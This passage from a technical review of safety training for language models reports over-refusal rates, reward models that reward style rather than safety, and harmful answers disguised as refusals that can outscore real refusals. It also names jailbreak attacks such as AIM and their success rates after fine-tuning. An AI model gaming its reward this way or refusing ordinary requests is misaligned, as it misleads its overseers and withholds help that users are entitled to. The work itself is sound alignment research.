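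Li and colleagues also kept the number of safety examples at 1,200 and varied the number of borderline examples. On their own test prompts, adding 600 borderline examples reduced wrong refusals from 12.0% to 4.0%, while unsafe answers rose from 0.85% to 1.45%. With 1,200 borderline examples, wrong refusals were 1.4% and unsafe answers 1.1%. These rates are much lower than those in the table because these test prompts resembled the training data. The models in the table also trained at a higher learning rate, so each step changed their weights more.

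Adding even a small number of harmless requests to the safety data can greatly reduce how often a model wrongly refuses, though attacks succeed more often. Zhang and colleagues added 100 harmless requests to their 1,000 safety examples. Across three versions of the reasoning model, the share of harmless requests refused fell from as much as 54.7% to between 6.7% and 12.0%, while the attack success rate rose from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%. The drop in refusals may be smaller in practice, because the 100 training requests and the 150 test requests all came from XSTest.

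Ordinary instructions are a weaker protection against over-refusal. In the experiment by Bianchi and colleagues with 2,000 safety demonstrations, these instructions made up 91% of the training mix, yet the model was still overcautious on more than half of the XSTest questions. An ordinary instruction, such as a request for a pie recipe, gives the model no practice in telling dangerous requests from ones that only sound dangerous.

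A developer who reports needing 1,000 safety examples should therefore also report how many harmless ones went with them. In Li and colleagues' final dataset, each safety example is balanced by a borderline one, so 1,000 safety examples would mean 2,000 in total. The borderline examples also take work to produce. One model makes a harmless request sound more dangerous, a second must classify it as unsafe or controversial, and a third checks that it is still harmless. A professional reviewer accepted 91% of a sample of 200.

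### How later training undoes safety

An amount of safety data that is enough at one stage may not be enough after the next round of training. Guan and colleagues trained three models with DPO on 5,406 filtered pairs, then fine-tuned them on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca-Cleaned, a public dataset. After this fine-tuning, the average success rate of AIM, a jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral character, rose from 2.7% to 43.6%.

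The average hides large differences between the models.

| Model | After DPO | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.7% | 86.9% |

AIM's average success rate against the same models without DPO also rose, from 41.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning on harmless data thus weakened both the safety that the models' original developers had built in and the safety that DPO had added. The models with DPO were still safer on average, and they wrongly refused 17.5% of harmless requests, down from 27.7%.

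The damage was much smaller on plain harmful requests, where the fine-tuning raised the DPO models' rate of harmful help from 0.4% to 3.6%. A developer who tested only plain requests could easily miss the problem.

Bianchi and colleagues had used the same number of instructions from the same dataset, but mixed their safety demonstrations in with them. Mixing may protect a model better than putting all the safety training first, though the two experiments are hard to compare because Bianchi and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks.

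A paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, claims that a single safety example can repair the damage to a model's safety. This holds only if the model has had safety training before. Such a model may still have most of what it learned, so that one example is enough to bring the old behaviour back. The count of one example leaves out the thousands used in the earlier training, just as Liang and colleagues' count of 4,000 samples leaves out the data used to train the reward model they repaired.

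Developers can also leave the model unchanged and block its harmful answers. Guan and colleagues applied a small classifier to a language model's internal activations to flag harmful answers, and replaced each flagged answer with a refusal. For the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model, average attack success fell from 50.0% to 4.2%, while wrong refusals rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. The attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who knew about the classifier might do better.

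### What carries over to reward models

A policy can become much safer just by learning to refuse requests that look dangerous. Its pretraining data already includes a great deal about crime, weapons and abuse, so it may need only a few hundred examples to learn to connect these topics with refusal. A reward model's task is harder because it has to compare different answers to the same request, including cautious answers that give away one useful detail and refusals that end with harmful advice.

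Guan and colleagues' results are consistent with this general habit. They trained policies with DPO on pairs about a single kind of harm, using 787 pairs for cybercrime and 1,500 each for physical harm and toxicity. This often made the models safer on other kinds of harm. A policy can refuse a request about poison after training only on requests about hacking, but a reward model ranking two answers about poison probably needs to distinguish dangerous details from harmless ones.

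Demonstrations can't teach that kind of ranking because they contain no unsafe answers. Contrastive pairs do, but the safe and unsafe answers usually differ so obviously that a reward model could do well by recognizing refusals. Recognizing refusals may be enough for a filter that catches blatant failures, but not for RLHF, where the policy may learn to give harmful answers that resemble a refusal.

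Zhang and colleagues found a subtle flaw of this kind in their training data. In some examples, the reasoning rejected the harmful request but considered playing along with the jailbreak's harmless parts, such as a character or a story format. They call this "weak vacillation". A safety classifier removed most other kinds of risky reasoning from the data, but the share of examples with weak vacillation rose from 33% to 66%.

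The researchers then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on sets of 250 examples. Removing every risky pattern except weak vacillation gave no improvement over the classifier's selection. Removing weak vacillation as well reduced attack success from 45% to 21%. A reward model that missed weak vacillation, as the classifier did, would score these answers highly, and adding more examples labeled by the classifier would not correct it.

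Bianchi and colleagues first trained the reward model that they used to measure harm only on red-team conversations, and it rated helpful answers to ordinary questions as harmful. Adding 2,000 ordinary examples, all labelled harmless, corrected this. That was more data than the policy had needed to become much safer, which was only a few hundred safety examples.

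## Experiments on whose unsafe responses are used

A successful red-team attack gives the developer a prompt and a harmful answer, and either may be useful for training. Liang and colleagues compared their targeted data with public pairs, but both the prompts and the answers differed. Their comparison therefore doesn't show whether, for the same prompts, it matters if the policy or another model wrote the harmful answers.

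There are two arguments for using the policy's own unsafe responses. First, in RLHF the reward model scores only responses that the policy writes, so it should be trained on responses of that kind. Second, if the policy writes both responses in a pair, the reward model can't pick the better one by detecting which model wrote it. But using two responses from the same outside model would also remove that shortcut.

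### How style can replace safety

Suppose a reward model scores each answer as

a · (style) + b · (safety),

where style is 1 if GPT-4o wrote the answer and 0 if the policy did, and safety is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one. In an invented dataset, GPT-4o wrote all the preferred answers, which are safe, and the policy wrote all the rejected ones, which are harmful. The gap in every pair is a + b, so raising either number lowers the loss.

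If style is easier to detect, a may reach 5 while b is still close to zero. The reward model then gives the right answer a 99.3% chance of being preferred, and the size of the gradient on each pair's score difference has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007. Training has almost stopped and the model has learned almost nothing about safety, but it would still do almost perfectly on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

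In RLHF, the policy writes every answer, so the gap between a safe answer and a harmful one is only b. The policy can also raise its score by imitating GPT-4o's style without becoming safer. If the policy had written both answers in every training pair, only a higher b, not style, could have lowered the loss.

### Seven sources of answers to the same prompts

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison. The researchers trained six language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, using the same 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF each time but changing where the answers came from. For some datasets, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool. For others, the researchers marked the policy's answer as rejected and an answer from elsewhere as preferred.

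They then gave each trained policy 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the average over the six policies.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's best, by reward model | Policy's worst, by reward model | 14.3% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 22.2% |
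| Original dataset | Original dataset | 25.7% |
| Best from six small models | Worst from six small models | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | Policy | 53.8% |
| Larger open model | Policy | 54.8% |
| Original dataset | Policy | 56.5% |

Pairs in which the policy wrote both answers gave the lowest attack success for all six models. Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs. But the policy's answers also appear in the three worst datasets, where they are always the rejected ones.

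Two rows of the table come close to testing whose unsafe responses to use. The original pairs and those in the last row have the same prompts and preferred answers and differ only in their rejected answers. Replacing other models' rejected answers with the policy's own more than doubled attack success and made all six policies less safe. Taken at face value, this is evidence against using the policy's own answers as the rejected ones.

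But the replacement also made the labels less reliable. People had compared the two answers in each original pair, whereas in the new pairs the policy's answer was marked as rejected only because the policy wrote it. The policies had already trained on 50,000 safety examples, so they may often have answered safely. Many pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF contain two unsafe answers, so in some new pairs a harmful answer was probably marked as better than a safe refusal. A red team would avoid most of these errors by having a judge confirm that the policy's answer is unsafe.

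Reversed labels are less likely to explain the poor results with GPT-4o, because it probably refused most of the harmful requests. The cause may instead have been a difference in style between GPT-4o's answers and the policy's. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps, and a simple linear classifier separated the two models' answers with almost no overlap in scores. When both answers came from the policy, the loss fell slowly and the scores overlapped much more.

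More overlap isn't always better, because it can also mean that the two answers hardly differ in safety or that the labels are inconsistent. Across all the datasets, Wang and colleagues found the lowest attack success where the classifier could separate the answers moderately well.

They also tried to find the cue that distinguished the two answers in each pair. They started with a dataset that paired the original preferred answers with the policy's own answers, which left attack success at 51%, and removed one difference between the paired answers at a time.

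| Change to the dataset | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Similar average length for preferred and rejected answers | 49% |
| No stray formatting marks | 60% |
| Equal relevance to the prompt, as rated by GPT-4 | 53% |

With 100 test requests, differences this small could easily be due to chance, but none of the changes came close to closing the gap. The remaining cue may be a combination of many small habits of wording. Bad labels would also remain after all three changes, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

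The comparison between the policy's own pairs and those from 11 models, including the policy itself, is fairer because a reward model chose the answers in both cases. Attack success was about eight points lower with the policy's own pairs, a much smaller difference than the forty points between those pairs and GPT-4o's. The gap between the best and worst answers may still be wider in the 11-model set, since 11 models probably produce more extreme answers than one.

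This eight-point advantage also depends on the measure, and an older test reverses it. That test counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a stock refusal phrase, and it gave a success rate of 54% with the policy's own pairs and 36% with pairs from 11 models. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more reliable, since a policy can decline without a stock phrase. Averaged over the whole scale, they also favour the policy's own pairs (1.8 compared with 2.1). Still, it would be unwise to treat the eight points as a precise estimate.

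### Fixed pairs and a changing policy

The answers in a fixed dataset can also become a poor match for the policy's own answers as the policy changes during training. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, attribute the weaker results of DPO on fixed data to this mismatch. Sampling new answers throughout training fixes it but takes a lot of compute, so they looked for a method that needs less. They hypothesized that training mostly changes which answers the policy prefers, while the range of answers it could give stays much the same. If so, a developer can sample the policy's answers once and update only their ranking.

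They do this with a small reward model made of linear classifiers that read the policy's internal activations at each layer. The reward model first picks the preferred and rejected answers from the policy's samples. During training, it scores each pair again, and its confidence sets the target for the policy. If the reward model is 90% confident, for example, the policy learns a 90% preference for the better answer rather than 100%.

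The table shows the average share of harmful answers on three sets of prompts, each rated by two judge models. The amount of computing is given relative to ordinary fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training data | Computing | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed public pairs | 2.0 | 25.7% | 25.7% | 10.8% |
| Own answers, sampled once and re-ranked | 2.1 | 21.4% | 24.6% | 7.2% |
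| Own answers, sampled throughout | 688 | 17.1% | 22.6% | 4.8% |

(The computing column is for the 7-billion-parameter models. For Qwen, Deng and colleagues give an average of 5.9% with re-ranking, but the six rates they list average 7.2%.)

Re-ranking changes the source of the answers, the source of the labels and the training objective. Another test on Llama-2-7B isolated the effect of the objective by using ordinary DPO on the policy's own answers, with labels from the small reward model. This gave 22.8% harmful answers, so about three of the 4.3 points gained came from the new answers and labels together, and the rest from updating the confidence during training. It is unknown how much of the three points came from changing the source of the answers alone.

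The small reward model and the 7-billion-parameter one used for sampling throughout training both learned from PKU-SafeRLHF, in which other models wrote the answers. They still ranked the policy's own answers well enough to make it safer than DPO on the public pairs did. Those other models are derived from Llama, which may have helped with the two Llama policies, but guiding Qwen with the larger reward model also cut its harmful answers by more than half. A reward model can evidently be useful without learning from the policy's own unsafe responses, though these two might have done better with them.

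### Slightly outdated answers

The newest answers aren't necessarily the best training data, either. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and a defending policy at the same time. The attacker rewrites a request, the policy answers it twice, and a judge model chooses the better answer. DPO then trains the policy on the pair, while the attacker learns from its successful attacks.

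They compared answers from the current policy with answers from a moving average of its weights over recent steps. If their decay rate of 0.95 has its usual meaning, the moving average keeps 95% of its old value at each step and lags the current policy by about 19 steps on average. Training lasted up to 1,000 steps. The table shows attack success against Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of jailbreak prompts.

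| Source of training answers | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training (original model) | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Current policy | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| Moving average | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

Paulus and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on its latest answers overfits to recent changes and becomes unstable, while averaging smooths those changes out. They call the averaged model's answers "off-policy", but that model is the same policy from slightly earlier in its training, with nearly the same style and weaknesses. The experiment therefore provides little evidence for using another model's answers. It does give developers a reason not to insist on answers from the policy's latest version, which doesn't conflict with the advantage Wang and colleagues found for a policy's own pairs.

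It does suggest that red-team answers can stay useful for a while as the policy changes. But it is hard to judge how long from a lag of about 19 steps, because a full round of safety training may change the policy far more.

### Refusals written by the policy

Several experiments change who writes the safe answers and use no unsafe ones. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, have a reasoning model write its own refusals. They put an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model the prompt is harmful and it should refuse. A safety classifier removes any unsafe responses, and the model then trains on the remaining refusals without the instruction. It also trains on its own ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

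For Qwen3-8B, this lowered the combined failure rate (the average of three harmful-answer rates and one over-refusal rate) from 19.6% to 4.50%. Lee and colleagues also trained the model on the same prompts with SafePath, an earlier method, and the rate was 11.50%. SafePath only trains the model to begin its reasoning with a fixed sentence about thinking of safety first, and it doesn't use refusals from another author. The gap is therefore mainly evidence that full refusals work better than a fixed opening.

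The researchers also swapped the data between two families of models, which is a better test of whether the data's source matters. Students' safety improved more when the data came from the other family. The table shows how many points each student's combined failure rate fell.

| Model being trained | Own data | Data from a similar-sized Qwen3 model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | 8.0 | 14.3 |
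| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B | 14.3 | 25.3 |

However, every swap made the student worse at reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, lost 22.6 points on reasoning tests after training on DeepSeek's data. Part of that loss may come from the answers to harmless prompts, which DeepSeek seems to have written as well as the refusals. Training a model on its own refusals seems to do more to preserve its other abilities than to make it safe.

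Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, found a similar tradeoff when they compared ThinkSafe with STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safe answers from a larger model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B resisted 92.0% of attacks after training on STAR-1 and 70.4% after ThinkSafe, but it wrongly refused 29.2% of harmless requests after STAR-1 and 4.2% after ThinkSafe. With Qwen3-4B, the two methods were about equally safe, and STAR-1 again caused more wrong refusals. This is weaker evidence than the swap because the prompts differed as well as the models that wrote the answers.

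Lee and colleagues had tested the same two methods on the same 7-billion-parameter model and found ThinkSafe safer on all three sets of harmful prompts. After training on STAR-1, Lee and colleagues' model gave harmful answers to 53% of HarmBench prompts, while Liu and colleagues' model did so for 1.5%. Lee and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, which may explain part of the difference. The details of training can matter more than who wrote the data.

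The choice of which answers to keep also affects the results. In another ThinkSafe experiment, Qwen3-8B answered each prompt five times without the instruction to refuse, and the researchers kept a prompt only if all five answers were safe. After training on this data, the failure rate was 21.3%, slightly higher than before training, although the model had again written all its own answers. A prompt that the model answers safely 90% of the time has a 59% chance of being kept, while one it answers safely 50% of the time has only a 3% chance. The filter therefore throws out the prompts that the model most needs to learn from. Red teaming seeks out those prompts, which may be a larger advantage than having the policy write the answers.

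### The price of the policy's own answers

A red team can usually collect the policy's own unsafe responses at no extra cost, because it has to run the policy anyway to find out whether an attack works, and each successful attack produces a harmful answer. Repeated sampling during training is what adds expense. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, it took more than 300 times as much computing as re-ranking.

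Sampling once can be nearly as good as sampling throughout training. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on two H100 processors to compare ThinkSafe, which samples once, with two methods that sample throughout.

| Method | Hours | Combined failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe, sampled once | 3.05 | 29.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 21.3 | 37.0% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.2 | 28.9% |

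In on-policy self-distillation, the model starts answering a harmful prompt in its usual way. A copy of the model, which is also given an instruction to refuse, serves as the teacher. At every token (a word or part of a word), training moves the model's predictions toward the teacher's. The model learns to stop partway through its own harmful answers and refuse, which it can't learn from a dataset of finished refusals.

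Liu and colleagues found that this method wastes much of its computing. The teacher is less often able to steer an answer back to safety when the harmful beginning is longer, so the later part of a long answer gives poor guidance. They therefore stopped answers after 128 tokens at first and allowed up to 1,024 only when the teacher could steer at least 75% of answers back to safety at that length. For Qwen3-1.7B, switching from a fixed limit of 1,024 tokens to this schedule reduced sampling time from 0.42 to 0.28 hours and raised the share of attacks the model resisted from 82.8% to 86.1%.

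They saved more by training only on the few tokens that matter for safety, such as the point where the model turns from complying to objecting. The complete method used about 7 tokens per answer instead of 654, and the share of attacks resisted rose to 91.2%. Most of the differences between the model and its teacher had been in style, which fits the idea that style can crowd out safety in training, even when the same model is both teacher and student.

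A reward model usually scores whole answers, so a developer can't just cut its training examples off after 128 tokens. But the result gives developers a reason to check where an answer becomes harmful. A reward model may learn little more from a long answer that turns harmful in its first sentence than from that sentence alone.

### Tests on reward models themselves

Experiments with DPO and refusal training are only indirect evidence about reward models. The mathematical experiment described earlier from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* is more direct evidence, because only the reward model trained on the policy's own answers improved the policy. But that experiment also varied more than which model wrote the answers, since a stronger or weaker model makes different mistakes.

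RewardBench 2 showed that it helps to start the reward model from the same base model as the policy, but a developer who does this can still train the reward model on unsafe responses from other sources.

The mathematical result seems to conflict with Deng and colleagues' success with reward models trained on other models' answers. This may be because harmful answers resemble each other more than wrong proofs do. Instructions for making a bomb have much the same content whoever writes them, while a wrong step in a proof can take many forms. If so, other models' unsafe responses would be a good substitute for the target model's own when the harm is blatant, but a poor one when the failure is subtle, such as an answer that starts as a refusal and then gives the instructions anyway.

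A direct test would have the policy and another model each write one safe and one harmful answer to the same prompts. Judges would match the harmful answers for severity, and the developer would train two copies of one reward model, one on the policy's pairs and one on the other model's. Both copies would then rank new pairs written by the policy. If one copy ranked 90% of them correctly and the other 93%, about 700 test pairs would be enough to make the difference twice its standard error. The test would be limited to prompts that draw harmful answers from both models, so it would miss the failures specific to the policy, where its own answers are probably hardest to replace.

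## Public prompts, synthetic examples and written rules as substitutes

A developer can download tens of thousands of unsafe responses instead of writing attacks, running a model and judging its answers. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, two public datasets from Peking University, contain harmful requests with answers and safety labels.

### Ready-made prompts and answers

| | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
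|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 16,851 | 44,600 |
| Source of prompts | Earlier red-team collections | Language models wrote 78% |
| Labelled answers | 99,734 | 265,000 |
| Source of answers | Alpaca-7B | Three models of the Alpaca type |
| Comparisons of two answers | 361,903 | 166,800 |
| Kinds of harm | 14 | 19, with three levels of severity |
| Labellers | More than 70 people | 28 people, assisted by GPT-4 |

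*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took many of its prompts from Anthropic's crowdworker campaign, keeping only the first question of each conversation. Alpaca-7B, an early open model with weak safety, wrote several answers to each prompt. About 55% of the labels are "unsafe", far more than a red team could expect against a well-trained policy.

The safety labels are more reliable than the comparisons. Crowdworkers agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 61% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful. If they make mistakes independently, each is right about 90% of the time when judging safety and 73% when comparing harm. A cost model trained on an earlier, smaller release classified 95.6% of held-out answers correctly as safe or unsafe, but agreed with the labelled comparisons only 74.4% of the time, which may be close to the best possible with such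 noisy labels. This difference in reliability is another reason to build contrastive pairs from the safety labels instead of using every comparison.

In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 labelled each answer in the dataset and explained its reasons before a person decided. The 28 annotators worked full-time for $8 to $9 an hour, or about $9,000 to $10,000 a week in total. Anyone who downloads the dataset avoids that cost.

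GPT-4 also did the first quality check, and human inspectors saw a batch only if at least 80% of a sample passed. GPT-4 and the crowdworkers agreed 82.3% of the time, but the crowdworkers could read GPT-4's verdict before giving their own, so this figure is a poor measure of how many mistakes they share.

### Results for models that didn't write the answers

The two datasets also provide a rough test of whether public answers work as well for a different policy. The original Alpaca wrote the answers in BeaverTails, while the original and two later versions wrote those in PKU-SafeRLHF. Ji and colleagues trained all three models on each dataset, using RLHF with separate reward and cost models. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat its starting version's on harmlessness.

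| Policy | Trained on BeaverTails | Trained on PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 83.7% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 63.8% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 77.1% | 92.5% |

BeaverTails worked nearly as well as the newer dataset for the model that wrote the BeaverTails answers, but much worse for the other two models. One would expect this if a cost model is most accurate on the kind of answers it was trained on.

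A direct comparison between the two trained versions of each model complicates this explanation. The PKU-SafeRLHF version won on harmlessness 86% to 92% of the time, including 88% for Alpaca 1. This suggests the newer dataset also has better prompts or labels, regardless of which model is trained on it.

An experiment with BeaverTails also found little benefit from using the policy's own answers. Ji and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with ordinary RLHF, once on Anthropic's public comparisons and once on comparisons of Alpaca's own answers. GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original on harmlessness 66.2% of the time in the first case and 68.6% in the second. Training separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness on Alpaca's answers produced a much larger gain, raising the rate to 82.6%.

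Public answers can also help a developer find errors in an existing reward model. At the 6.8% error rate assumed earlier for generic pairs, a reward model would misrank about 11,300 of the PKU-SafeRLHF comparisons. One scoring run would find them, without any attacks. But many of these apparent errors would come from wrong labels, so somebody would have to check them before training.

Checking a dataset can't reveal failures that it doesn't contain. BeaverTails uses only opening questions, so it leaves out attacks that develop over several turns. Models wrote most of the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts from a description and examples of each kind of harm, with instructions to write harmful questions rather than tricks for getting past a refusal. Ji, Hong and colleagues say that fields such as law, medicine and finance need further labelling by experts. Both datasets record the failures of models much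 weaker than current ones.

### Public prompts with the policy's own answers

A developer can combine the two approaches by running public prompts through the current policy, labeling the answers with a judge model, and training the reward model on the failures. BeaverTails did this for Alpaca-7B, with people as judges. The developer doesn't have to write the attacks, which cost an assumed $2 each in the earlier calculation, and still gets model-specific unsafe responses. The policy should also generate the safe answers, to avoid the problems with mixed sources described in the previous section.

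The savings shrink as the policy becomes safer. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI models on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, using five answers per prompt. A model trained only for helpfulness gave unsafe answers 30.7% of the time. After safety training with human labels, the rate was 0.18%, or about 7 of 3,950 answers.

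With the prices and judge error rates assumed earlier, confirming 1,000 unsafe responses would take about 3,400 attempts and cost $1,100 at the higher rate. At 0.18%, it would take about 579,000 attempts and cost $31,000. Most of that money would go to people rejecting about 23,000 safe answers that the judge had flagged. The policy would also have to answer each of the 790 prompts more than 700 times, so the failures would probably be very repetitive.

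The 0.18% figure is uncertain. It comes from Mu and colleagues' own judge, while two other automated judges flagged 1.0% and 1.2% of the same model's answers. Depending on the judge, between about 7 and 49 answers were flagged as unsafe, and many of those flags could be false.

Public prompts are still a cheap way to first test a new policy for known weaknesses. Once the policy refuses nearly all of these prompts, the developer needs new attacks and no longer saves money on writing prompts.

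### Expanding a small set of human attacks

If new attacks are expensive, a developer might pay people to write a few hundred and have a language model generate thousands of similar ones. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on a language-inference classifier, not a reward model. The classifier predicts whether one piece of text supports another, contradicts it or does neither.

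In an earlier project, people wrote examples to fool such classifiers over three rounds, and researchers trained stronger classifiers between rounds. Sinha and colleagues trained a text generator on attacks from the first round and had it write 10,000 new ones. They trained a classifier on the generated attacks and tested it on human attacks from all three rounds. The table shows the classifier's accuracy for different numbers of human examples given to the generator.

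| Human examples for the generator | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic attacks | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| 100 | 33.0% | 27.8% | 28.9% |
| 500 | 37.1% | 30.8% | 32.6% |
| 1,024 | 42.7% | 36.5% | 36.1% |
| 4,096 | 43.3% | 37.8% | 37.1% |
| 16,900 | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.1% |

With about 1,000 human examples, the synthetic attacks improved accuracy on both later rounds by four to seven points. With 500, accuracy rose on one round and fell on the other. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the gains don't generalize below that number. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 examples added only about one point on each later round.

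Sinha and colleagues gave the generator only 1,000 human attacks, but the classifier had already trained on all 16,900 from the first round. A developer who had collected just 1,000 attacks might get a smaller benefit. The later attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody tried to fool the improved classifier. Its best accuracy on them was about 40%, compared with about 33% for random guessing among three options.

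The study also found that attacks with a high success rate aren't necessarily useful for training. TextFooler, a program that replaces important words with similar ones, fooled the classifier 98% of the time. Training on its attacks lowered accuracy on the second round from 32.5% to 27.9% and raised it by less than a percentage point on the third. The generator that imitated people fooled the classifier less often, 87% of the time, but training on its attacks helped much more. The rate at which a method finds failures is therefore a poor guide to how much a reward model will learn from them.

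Only 39% of a sample of the imitated attacks had the right label, compared with 51% of TextFooler's. Reward models may not tolerate this many wrong labels. A preference pair has only two possible orders, so if most of the labels are wrong, the reward model learns to score harmful answers above safe ones.

PKU-SafeRLHF applies a similar idea to harmful requests. The researchers selected 30 examples for each of 19 kinds of harm, 570 in total, to guide the language models that wrote about 34,600 prompts, or roughly 60 per example. This shows that a small set can be expanded with little manual selection, but it doesn't show how useful a synthetic prompt is compared with a human-written one.

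A generator mostly produces variations on what it has seen. In one case from Sinha and colleagues, the human attacks included a statement about population growth in Nassau County and another about the Crystal Mountain resort. A second version of their generator combined the two into a claim that the population of Crystal Mountain had grown. Combining known attacks this way can fill gaps between them, but it is unlikely to produce a tactic that none of the human attackers tried. Safety training can also make a generator refuse to write certain attacks, which leaves further gaps.

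### Replacing examples with rules

A developer can also describe good and bad answers in writing and have a language model apply the description. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers according to written principles, and its choices replace human harmlessness labels in the reward model's training data. Mu and colleagues object that principles such as "choose the less harmful answer" are too general, because they leave the model to decide what counts as harmful.

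Their alternative, Rule Based Rewards, breaks the decision into narrow questions. It works in five steps.

1. The developer writes a policy on which requests the model should refuse and how. The experiments covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm.
2. The developer turns the policy into propositions, which are statements about an answer that are either true or false, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticizes the user". Rules then define which combinations make an answer ideal, flawed or unacceptable.
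3. A judge model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Researchers labelled the final answers in 518 conversations by hand and used them to improve the judge's instructions.
4. A language model writes four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these are one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content.
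5. A short calculation finds the weight of each judgement that best puts these answers in the right order.

The total reward for answer c to prompt p is

R_total(p, c) = R(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c),

where R is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is a probability from the judge and each w is its weight. Some of the φ values combine several propositions into a probability that the answer is, for example, ideal. The calculation penalizes any pair in which the better answer doesn't lead by at least one point. With only about 20 weights to set, it takes minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each type of response were enough for a low error rate.

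In an invented example, the ordinary reward model gives 2 points to instructions for a burglary and 0.5 to a refusal. The rules add 1 point times the probability that the answer refuses and subtract 4 points times the probability that it contains forbidden content. If the judge puts these probabilities at 3% and 95% for the instructions, their total is 2 + 0.03 − 3.80 = −1.77. If it puts them at 98% and 2% for the refusal, the total is 0.5 + 0.98 − 0.08 = 1.40, so the refusal now scores higher than the instructions.

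The judge applies the rules to every answer the policy writes during reinforcement learning, so it always grades the current policy's own answers, and the developer doesn't need a stored collection of that policy's unsafe responses. But the judge has to answer 13 to 18 yes-or-no questions about each response. The judge also has to be large. Average accuracy on the hand-labelled answers was 93.6% for the largest model, which was comparable in size to GPT-4, but only 74.8% for the next size down.

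The way the developer combines the judgements also affects the result. In a BeaverTails experiment, Ji and colleagues replaced their cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each kind of harm. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to the original on harmlessness 59.1% of the time when they averaged the 14 probabilities and 64.5% when they used the highest. With the cost model trained on comparisons, the figure was 82.6%. Averaging can understate a serious violation, because an answer with a probability of 1 for one kind of harm and 0 for the others scores only 1/14, or about 0.07.

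### Rules compared with human labels

Mu and colleagues compared their method with a reward model trained on human labels for the same set of safety prompts. Experienced annotators rated four answers to each prompt on a scale of 1 to 7. This came to about 27,000 answers, more than 50 times as many as the 518 labelled for the rules. The table shows the results for the largest policies. The first two columns come from researchers who didn't know which model wrote each answer, and the third comes from the automated judge.

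| Safety training | Unsafe answers | Wrong refusals | Unsafe answers on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% |
| Human labels | 0.0% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Written rules | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% |

The rules removed most of the unsafe answers and added few refusals. Human labels removed nearly all of the unsafe answers but made the policy refuse about one in seven harmless requests. Mu and colleagues prefer the rules because the policy trained with them scores 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and helpfulness, compared with 91.7 for the policy trained on human labels. But the policy without safety training also scores higher than the one trained on human labels, at 95.8. A developer worried about severe harm may care more about the rate of unsafe answers on WildChat, which was 4.0% with the rules and 0.2% with human labels.

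The human labels also had a flaw that better instructions could have prevented. The first policy trained on them refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal rated as bad, so the reward model learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers added more refusals rated as bad and used the corrected version for the comparison. More balanced labels might have reduced wrong refusals further.

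A small amount of human work produced better results with rules than with human labels alone. When Mu and colleagues cut the human labels to 518 answers, a medium-sized policy's combined score fell from 85.7 to 81.5, while training with the rules gave 94.1. The comparison is approximate because different people labelled the two sets. Adding the rules to the reward model trained on all the human labels gave 93.9, so the two methods can be combined.

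### Errors that rules and judges share

Rules still need prompts that make the policy fail. If none of the 6,700 prompts uses a certain trick, the policy may never write the harmful answer that the rules would penalize. Rules can also miss a harmful answer that looks like a refusal. In the burglary example, suppose the instructions begin with an apology, and the judge gives a 90% chance that the answer is a refusal and only a 10% chance that it contains forbidden content. The total becomes 2 + 0.90 − 0.40 = 2.50, more than the real refusal's 1.40, so training would reward the disguised instructions.

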